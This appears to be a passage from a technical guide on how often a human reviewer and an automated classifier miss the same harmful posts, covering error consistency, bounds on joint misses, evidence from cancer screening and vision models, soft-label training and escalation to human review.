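With r = 0.27, joint misses are 1.27 times as frequent as they would be if the checks missed posts independently when each check misses half the harmful posts, 3.4 times when each misses 10%, and almost 28 times when each misses 1%. A low correlation is therefore least reassuring when both checks miss few harmful posts.

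The count of 30 joint misses has a 95% interval of about 20 to 43. The interval for the ratio of 3.75 is about 2.9 to 4.9, so 1,000 harmful posts are more than enough to reject independence here. A sample of 100 would be too small, because it would contain about three joint misses, and the interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which includes the 0.8 that independence predicts. Estimating the joint miss rate to within about 20% of its value would take nearly 100 joint misses, or about 3,200 harmful posts.

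Finding no joint misses among 300 harmful posts would prove little, because the true rate could still be about 1%, and independence predicts 0.8%.

These intervals assume that the posts are unrelated. If 12 of the 30 joint misses are copies of one image, the true uncertainty is larger, and the team should treat the copies as one cluster when calculating the interval. A second specialist should also recheck all 30, because any that are harmless are not joint misses.

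A team that has only the posts at least one check caught can't test whether the checks miss posts independently by calculating the number both missed from the other three counts. That calculation, which ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping, already assumes independence. Here it gives 70 × 50 / 850, or about 4 joint misses instead of 30, because the assumption is wrong.

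### Error consistency

Vision researchers often use a single number for shared errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, called it error consistency. They applied Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

c_obs is the share of items on which both checks are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share that independence predicts from their accuracies. In the example, c_obs is 0.88 and c_exp is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08, or 0.836, so κ is 0.27, with a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.36. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means both checks fail on exactly the same items.

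Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as a rate of copying. If one judge copies the other's result on a share of items and judges the rest at random with the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied. In the example, where the accuracies differ slightly, the overlap is what we would see if the classifier copied the person's result on 24% of posts. Shared difficulty can produce the same figure without any copying.

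This reading is unreliable when the accuracies differ a lot. If either side is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other does, and a mismatch in accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose people still miss 100 of the 1,000 posts, but the classifier misses only 20, and people miss all of those too. A reviewer would then catch none of the classifier's misses. Yet κ is just 0.31, the highest value possible with these miss rates. That is barely above the 0.27 in the main example, where people catch most of what the classifier misses.

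Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. These targets suit a laboratory, where researchers can make the images harder. A moderation team could reach 75% only by choosing harder posts, which would change what it is measuring. A better option is to publish the whole two-by-two table, from which anyone can calculate κ.

κ also depends on which posts are included. If 3% of posts are harmful and each check independently flags 2% of harmless posts by mistake, κ falls from 0.27 over harmful posts to 0.04 over all posts. This happens because most errors are then false alarms, which obscure the overlap in misses.

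### From κ back to joint errors

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, show that κ is a rescaled covariance. Let m be 1 when a model gets an item right and 0 when it doesn't, and let p be the share of people who get the item right. Expanding c_obs − c_exp gives twice the covariance of m and p, so

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m,p)}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The two checks' wrong answers have the same covariance as their right ones, κ(1 − c_exp)/2, so this is the difficulty covariance when every item is harmful. A reader who has κ and both accuracies can therefore calculate how often both checks fail by multiplying their error rates and adding this covariance. In the worked example, that is 0.008 + 0.022, or 3%.

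The August 2026 paper compares 45 vision models with ten people who identified objects from black silhouettes, choosing among 16 categories. The last two columns below are calculated from its published figures.

| Paired with an average person | Accuracy | κ | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 71.9% | 0.49 | 7.9% | about 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 | 6.3% | 17.5% |
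| GPT-5.2 | 81.2% | 0.46 | 5.3% | 13.6% |
| ResNet-50 (an older image network) | 73.8% | 0.32 | 7.4% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 | 4.9% | 10.6% |

GPT-5.2 and a person get the same item wrong as often as ResNet-50 and a person do, although κ is much higher for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them are on items that people also get wrong. Opus 4.6 is more accurate than the average person, yet it shares almost as many errors with a person as a second person would. Someone choosing a second check by its κ or accuracy could easily choose the wrong one.

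The test had only 80 images, so small differences between models mean little. It also had 16 categories, so two wrong answers about the same image may differ, whereas two checks that are wrong about a harmful post have both passed it.

Earlier networks had much less in common with people. Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.07 between people and ResNet-50 on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, compared with 0.33 between two people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) collected 11,400 judgments of heavily distorted photographs from 19 people. Their models' κ with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, even though the best models were at least as accurate as the best people.

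Athreya and Malladi found four models, all commercial, whose κ with people matched or exceeded the average κ between two people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 had a κ below that average. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee human-like errors, but some vision models now make them.

### The same checks on a different mix of cases

Strigini and colleagues modelled a radiologist who reads mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. A cancer can be missed because neither the radiologist nor the software notices it, or because the radiologist looks at the right spot and decides that it is harmless. The two can back each other up only in noticing the cancer, because the radiologist alone makes the final decision. The probability that both fail to notice it is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures.

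This model assumes that the radiologist studies the film first and looks at the marks afterwards. Strigini and colleagues doubted that people would keep to this, so they built a second model in which the marks can influence the radiologist in any way. They illustrated it with made-up but realistic numbers:

| Cancers | Share in trial | Share in the field | Software fails to mark | Radiologist misses if marked | Radiologist misses if unmarked | Radiologist misses overall |
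|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 14.3% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 60.5% |

The pair misses 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in the field. The field rate is lower because there are fewer difficult cases, not because the radiologist or the software performs better. A team can use test results to estimate the miss rate in live use by measuring the pair's miss rate for each type of case and weighting it by that type's share of live cases. This works only if the types are narrow enough that cases within each are about equally hard, and if people behave the same way in both settings.

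Measures of dependence also change with the mix, sometimes in the opposite direction. In the easy/hard example, joint misses are about six times as frequent as they would be if the checks were independent. If a team built a test set with equal numbers of easy and hard posts and forgot to reweight, it would find joint misses on 10% of posts, compared with 5.3% expected under independence, a ratio of only 1.9. The team would greatly overstate the joint miss rate and greatly understate the dependence between the checks. With hard posts only, the ratio would be exactly 1, because difficulty would not vary.

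Error consistency also depends on the mix of easy and hard inputs. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped distorted images by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy. Convolutional networks, an older design, matched people's errors better than vision transformers did on mildly distorted images, but the order reversed on severely distorted ones. When images were so distorted that people could only guess, even two people's errors hardly overlapped. A single κ for all these images would describe none of the groups well.

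Xu and colleagues found no model that came close to the agreement between two people. Their models were mostly older than the four that came close on silhouettes, and the images were different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### When the reviewer sees the machine's output

In the mammography example, the 18.9% of cancers missed in the field include 4.8% that the software also failed to mark and 14.1% that it marked but the radiologist dismissed, so most of the failures are not joint misses. Perfect software would still leave 16.6% of cancers undetected, because the radiologist can dismiss its marks. The same applies to a platform where a classifier highlights posts but a reviewer can clear any of them.

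Strigini and colleagues used the model to estimate where better software would help most. Cutting the software's failures on easy cancers by 90% lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although easy cancers are nine times as common. A mark from the software makes little difference to the radiologist on easy cancers, where 14% are missed with a mark and 18% without, but apparently a large difference on difficult ones, where the rates are 40% and 90%.

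The software's influence may not explain that last gap. The "difficult" group may contain some cancers that the radiologist and the software both tend to notice and others that both tend to overlook. The radiologist would then do better on marked cancers even without seeing the marks. A moderation team can separate the two explanations by randomly choosing which reviewers see the classifier's score for each post.

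There is good reason to expect that seeing the classifier's scores influences reviewers. *The message matters*, a paper on computer-aided cancer detection, describes an "over-reliance effect" in earlier experiments. People missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but when it failed to mark a cancer, they missed more than people working without software. A team whose reviewers see scores should therefore count twice, once with scores hidden to measure shared difficulty and once with the live screen to measure how many harmful inputs get past both checks.

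*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* gives an actual count of shared misses among 31 cancers found after human readers had passed the screening mammogram. The software marked the right place in 16, so both checks missed the other 15. It marked 10 of the 11 cancers that a later review judged to be clear oversights, but only 5 of the 20 that had shown minimal signs. (These add up to 15, not 16, and the difference is unexplained.) The software therefore caught most of the cancers that readers had clearly overlooked but missed most of those that were hard to see. Without the software's miss rate on cancers that readers caught, we can't calculate the ratio of shared misses to the number expected if the two checks failed independently.

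Nineteen radiologists then read these films, mixed with 89 cancer-free cases. They identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it. If they had acted on every correct mark, they would have identified it in at least 52%. But the software had also marked 82% of the cancer-free cases, so it was reasonable to dismiss many of its marks. The radiologists' false alarms still rose from 16.9% to 23.9% with the software.

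### A limit that needs no paired count

Sometimes nobody has both verdicts on the same posts. One company may have tested its reviewers and another its classifier, for example. If both tests used representative samples of the same kind of harmful post, and the two checks judge separately, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still limits the joint miss rate:

$$E[hm] \le \sqrt{E[h^2]\,E[m^2]}.$$

E[h²] is the probability that two reviewers drawn at random both miss the same post, and E[m²] is the same probability for two training runs of the classifier. In the easy/hard example, these probabilities are 2.54% and 1.61%. The square root of their product is 2.02%, almost exactly the true joint miss rate.

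The limit is close to the true rate here because the same posts are hard for both checks, in nearly the same proportions. If the hard tenth for one check didn't overlap at all with the hard tenth for the other, the true rate would be only 0.15%, but the limit would still be 2.02%. So the limit gives a worst case but doesn't show whether difficulty is shared.

To estimate E[h²], a team needs at least two independent reviewers per post. With more than two, it should count the share of pairs of reviewers in which both are wrong. Squaring each post's observed error rate overestimates E[h²], because chance variation between reviewers adds to the result.

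For one fixed classifier, m is always 0 or 1, so E[m²] equals its miss rate. With a miss rate of 4.9%, the limit rises to 3.5%, which is still tighter than the 4.9% limit from the miss rates alone.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, found another limit while assessing the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. They knew how often the hardware in one system failed on each type of emergency, but only the average failure rate of the software in the other. For the worst case, they assigned as many of the software's failures as possible to the type of emergency where the hardware was weakest, then to the next weakest, and so on.

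In the easy/hard example, this means placing all of the classifier's misses, 4.9% of harmful posts, in the hard tenth, where people miss half. The joint miss rate is then at most 2.45%. To calculate this limit, the team needs people's miss rate for each group of posts, but only the overall miss rate for the classifier.

Bishop and colleagues warn that the result is too optimistic if difficulty varies within a group. Suppose people always miss half the hard posts and never miss the other half. Their miss rate for the group is 50%, but all the classifier's misses could fall on the posts that people always miss, so the joint miss rate could be as high as 4.9%. When combining several types into one group, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014), in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*, suggest using the highest failure rate among them. For the hard posts that rate would be 100%,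 which gives the correct limit of 4.9%.

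## What to change when difficulty turns out to be shared

A team that finds too many joint misses can change how it trains the classifier, which posts it sends to people, or what reviewers have to go on when they judge them. To test whether a change has worked, it helps to rewrite the difficulty covariance. If one trained classifier misses a share b of harmful posts, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,m) = b(1-b)\,(h_{\text{missed}} - h_{\text{caught}}),$$

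where h_missed is people's miss rate on the posts that the classifier misses, and h_caught is their miss rate on the posts it catches. In the previous section's count of 1,000 harmful posts, b is 8% and the two human miss rates are 37.5% and 7.6%, so the covariance is 2.2%. A change to human review lowers the covariance only if it narrows the gap between those two rates.

### Training on annotators' disagreement

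Soft labels keep the split among annotators that a majority label discards. If three of five annotators call a post harmful, the training target is 0.6 for "harmful" and 0.4 for "harmless".

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. For each kind, they trained a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained model, using ten random starting points.

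| Dataset | Correlation of human and model entropy, majority labels | Same, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.13 | 0.28 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10H, hard subset | 0.35 | 0.49 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Training on soft labels brings a classifier's uncertainty closer to people's. But Singh and colleagues go too far in claiming that these models are uncertain "precisely where humans are", since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variance. They also chose the CIFAR-10H images to cover the whole range of human disagreement, which tends to raise the correlation.

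*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* reports a stronger match on handwritten digits. The rank correlation between a network's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.62 to −0.71 for networks trained on soft labels and −0.34 to −0.47 for those trained on majority labels. These figures come from data maps, which normally describe training items. If these maps did too, the soft-label networks were trained on the annotators' split for the same images used in the comparison.

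The same paper separates the effect of soft labels from that of collecting new labels. In a set of computer-generated ambiguous digits, new annotators changed the most common label on about a third of the images. Where they disagreed with one another, training on their majority label raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, and switching to soft labels added another 4 to 6. Accuracy here means agreement with those annotators' most common label, so the gain shows that the network became more like them, which does not make it more useful as a second check.

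*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tested BERT on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. One version was trained on majority labels, another on soft labels, and a third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, as in Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' model. In the table, "boundary posts" are those on which the annotators split between hateful and offensive.

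| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, boundary posts | Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 59.5% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 60.5% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 55.3% | 0.50 |

Both alternatives made the classifier less confident in its mistakes but did not reliably improve its accuracy on boundary posts. This is partly because accuracy is scored against the majority label. The three annotators split two to one on every boundary post, so even they match that label only 67% of the time, and no training method is likely to do much better. The confidence figures also cover only errors. If confidence fell just as much on correct answers, it would be no more useful for identifying mistakes.

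A classifier that perfectly matched human doubt would still not be an independent check. Suppose its score for each post is the share of people who would call the post harmful, and it blocks posts that score at least 0.5. It then misses every harmful post that most people miss, and no others. In the opening example, suppose 30% of people miss each post in one half of the hard posts, and 70% miss each post in the other half. The classifier misses all of the second half, which is 5% of harmful posts, and people miss 70% of those. So 3.5% of harmful posts get past both checks, compared with 2.02% for the original classifier, which had almost the same miss rate on its own.

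The scores would still be a good warning. A threshold of 0.25 would catch every harmful post that 30% of people recognise as harmful, but it would also block every harmless post that at least a quarter of people call harmful. A coded insult that nobody in the pool recognises would score 0 and pass at any threshold above 0.

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed Polish safety classifier trained on soft labels. About 1,500 volunteers gave 6,885 texts seven or eight ratings each, and the classifier learned to predict the percentage who chose each category. The developers later corrected the threshold for crime. In the smaller model, this cut false alarms on real user prompts from 1.20% to 0.63%, but also cut the share of harmful prompts caught in a mostly crime-related test from 70% to 56%. The choice of threshold can thus affect misses more than the choice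 of training labels does. Hate was the classifier's weakest category, but Wróbel and colleagues report no version trained on majority labels, so we can't tell whether soft labels helped there.

### Sending uncertain posts to people

A common use of a classifier's uncertainty is to let the classifier decide the clear posts and send the uncertain ones to people. This lowers the miss rate only if people miss fewer of the uncertain posts than the classifier does.

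In the opening example, the classifier alone misses 4.9% of harmful posts. If the team sends the hard tenth to reviewers, whose decision is final, the total rises to 5.9%, because reviewers miss 50% of the hard posts and the classifier misses only 40%. A planner who used the reviewers' average miss rate of 6.8% would wrongly expect the total to fall to about 1.6%. If the classifier can still block a post that the reviewer approves, the total is 2.9%. The team should therefore be cautious about letting a reviewer's approval override the classifier's block.

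Research on escalation has often assumed that this problem doesn't exist. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) scored toxicity classifiers together with a simulated moderator who was always right. In the example, such a moderator would lower the miss rate to 0.9%.

In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) had a classifier abstain when its probabilities were far from an estimate of how annotators would divide. On ChaosNLI, the best version could answer 36% of items at 90% accuracy, compared with 8% for a classifier that abstained according to its own confidence. On hate speech from the same sources as the training data, the figures were 70% and 69%, although the method helped on hate speech from other datasets. Khurana and colleagues point out that work on abstention implicitly assumes a better fallback. For posts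 that divide annotators, the fallback is often more people like those annotators, who may also disagree.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 news-site comments. The model's confidence was almost unrelated to annotator disagreement (rank correlation −0.04). Asking it six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and averaging its uncertainty over the answers raised the correlation to 0.60. The improvement disappeared on a hate speech dataset from another platform.

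The six-question signal, the better signal of disagreement, was a poor guide to which comments to escalate. Yadav set a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a review. The average penalty was 0.546 when comments were chosen at random, 0.542 when they were chosen by the six-question signal and 0.504 when they were chosen by the model's own confidence. A team that wants people to settle contested policy questions should therefore escalate different comments from a team that wants fewer serious mistakes.

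These costs also assume that the reviewer's decision is final and correct, which changes the answer when difficulty is shared. Suppose a comment has a 15% chance of being toxic. Leaving it up has an expected cost of 0.15 × 5, or 0.75, so a review at 0.5 looks worthwhile. But if reviewers miss half of the toxic comments like this one, a review raises the expected cost to 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 × 5, or 0.875, and the team would do better to skip it.

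Two studies measured how well people did on the escalated items. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people's fell only to 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy would have been 90.6% if people had maintained their usual 80.6%, so shared difficulty removed nearly half of the expected gain. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which probably overstates the result a little.

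Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had less success with 3,957 items from eight safety-related datasets, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. The majority of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic on 65.3%. The human majority was right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, so both were wrong on 22% of all items, compared with 13% if their errors were independent. Always picking the right answer when either had it would give 78% accuracy. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, even the routing rule that did best on the test items averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two judges. One likely reason is that Sonnet's stated confidence only moderately separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

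Comparing people's and the classifier's miss rates on a sample of escalated posts is a simpler and more reliable way to judge whether escalation can help than setting a limit on error correlation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a correlation above which rules that combine two judges' answers by confidence can't help. They put this limit at 0.8 for two judges who are each right 80% of the time. But their formula is an approximation for judges who do little better than guessing, and at 80% accuracy it gives 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

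### What reviewers see of the classifier's answer

Escalated posts often come with the classifier's output, which can increase the overlap in errors. When Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But human accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the share of items that both got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%. They did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of showing the answers, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

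The effect of AI help depends on what people are shown. Jain and colleagues found that people did worse on sentences the AI had misjudged if they saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence. When people saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. This raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. In a later round, when participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence, did harm.

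*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a weak AI can make a worker less accurate than no AI at all. If the AI's opinion rests partly on evidence the worker has already seen, a worker who treats that opinion as new evidence counts the same evidence twice.

### Giving the second check something the first lacked

Better reviewing doesn't necessarily reduce shared misses. In the table below, two changes to the opening example each reduce people's miss rate from 6.8% to 5.0%.

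| Change to human review | People miss | Both miss | Difficulty covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.02% | 1.69% |
| No more misses on easy posts | 5.0% | 2.00% | 1.76% |
| Misses on hard posts cut from 50% to 32% | 5.0% | 1.30% | 1.05% |

Extra annotator training that only prevents careless mistakes on easy posts would look as good in a quality report as a change that prevents a third of the misses that annotators and the classifier share.

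Showing more context may help when labellers and the classifier saw only isolated posts. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues in which annotators judged 250 Wikipedia discussion comments with and without the title and the previous comment. The context changed 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. That is only about a dozen comments, but they could matter a lot if the classifier misses them. A team can test this by showing the conversation to a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two halves' miss rates on the same harmful posts. If context lowers the covariance, people's miss rate will fall more on posts the classifier misses than on those it catches.

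The same design can test whether extra time helps. Davidson's participants took longer over hard choices, but they set their own pace, so the experiment can't show whether more time would improve their judgments. The two groups should work during the same weeks, because annotators may improve between rounds anyway. The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues went from 75.1% to 82.7% without any help, and in a before-and-after comparison such an improvement would look like an effect of the extra time.

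These tests need many harmful posts that the classifier missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in people's miss rate on those posts from 37.5% to 25%, a team needs about 210 judgments in each group. If the classifier misses 8% of harmful posts and each missed post gets one judgment per group, the team needs to start with about 2,600 harmful posts.

Expert reviewers may help less than expected. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the expert's average kappa with individual crowd workers was 0.65, while the workers' average kappa with one another was 0.47. This is good evidence that the crowd's majority labels are reasonable, but it also means that the expert saw most comments much as the crowd did and would probably miss much of what the crowd missed. In a different field, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists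 did not reliably agree on the safety of AI answers about mental health. When experts disagree like this, having one of them review the hard cases doesn't establish which answer is right.

People in the group a post targets may know things that other reviewers don't. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outside annotators missed harm in content about Asian people more often than group members did. For content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members did. Recruiting group members could therefore reduce misses for some groups and mainly reduce false alarms for others, so a team should measure the effect for each group separately.

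To test any kind of expert, a team needs experts and ordinary reviewers to judge the same harmful posts. The team can't use the experts' first judgments as the reference labels, because the experts would then appear to miss nothing.

The team can also retrain the classifier on labels other than the ordinary annotators' majority vote. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model that predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it. Information about annotators' backgrounds and online experiences reduced the average error in predicting one person's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 on a five-point scale. A classifier built on such predictions could catch a post that the majority passes, if the annotators included enough members of the targeted group. Fleisig and colleagues did not test whether such a classifier misses different posts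 than reviewers do.

Adding a model from another company is a weaker remedy. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found substantial positive correlations between the errors of different models, including those from different families. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to detect AI-generated legal evidence in 999 images. The models' results correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, but with people's at only 0.26 to 0.34. A team whose current classifier misses too much would probably gain more from adding a person than from adding a second model of the same general kind.

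To test a new training signal, a team can train two classifiers that differ only in their labels, run both on the same harmful posts, and count the posts each classifier misses that people also miss. Comparing accuracy alone could lead the team to choose the wrong classifier. In the opening example, a new classifier that misses 10% of easy posts and 10% of hard posts has twice the miss rate of the old one. But the covariance between its misses and people's is zero, so only 0.68% of harmful posts get past both checks, a third of the old figure.

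### What a safety argument may claim

A safety argument is a written case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose the argument relies on a person with a miss rate of 10% and a classifier with a miss rate of 8%, either of which can stop a post. The team's measurements determine what it can claim about the pair.

If the team has measured the covariance and found it small, they can state the joint miss rate and its uncertainty in the argument. Eight joint misses in 1,000 harmful posts would match independence exactly, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%. The team could then claim that "at most about 1.6% of harmful posts like those sampled get past both checks". "The checks fail independently" would be too strong, because the covariance over all posts can be near zero even when both checks usually miss one type of post. That claim would also have to hold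 for future posts. If attackers in the opening example learned to send only hard posts, the joint miss rate would rise from 2% to 20%.

The second check can still be useful when the measured covariance is large. With 30 joint misses in 1,000 harmful posts, the team can report that about 3%, and at most 4.3%, get past both checks, and that people catch roughly five in eight of the posts the classifier misses. It should also describe the kinds of post that both miss. If the team then adds context or retrains the classifier, it has to keep using the 3% estimate until it has counted joint misses again on new posts, because it designed the change around the old ones.

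Without a measurement, the team can't justify multiplying the two miss rates to get 0.8%. It can claim that at most 8% of harmful posts get past both checks, because the pair can't miss more than the better check misses alone. If it has the data, it can use the tighter upper bound from the previous section instead. The 8% holds only if the team measured the classifier on the same mix of posts that the pair will face, and if a reviewer's approval can't cancel the classifier's block. Where a post gets through if *either* check fails, as in a queue that reviewers work through from the top, the team can promise only that no more than 18% will get through.
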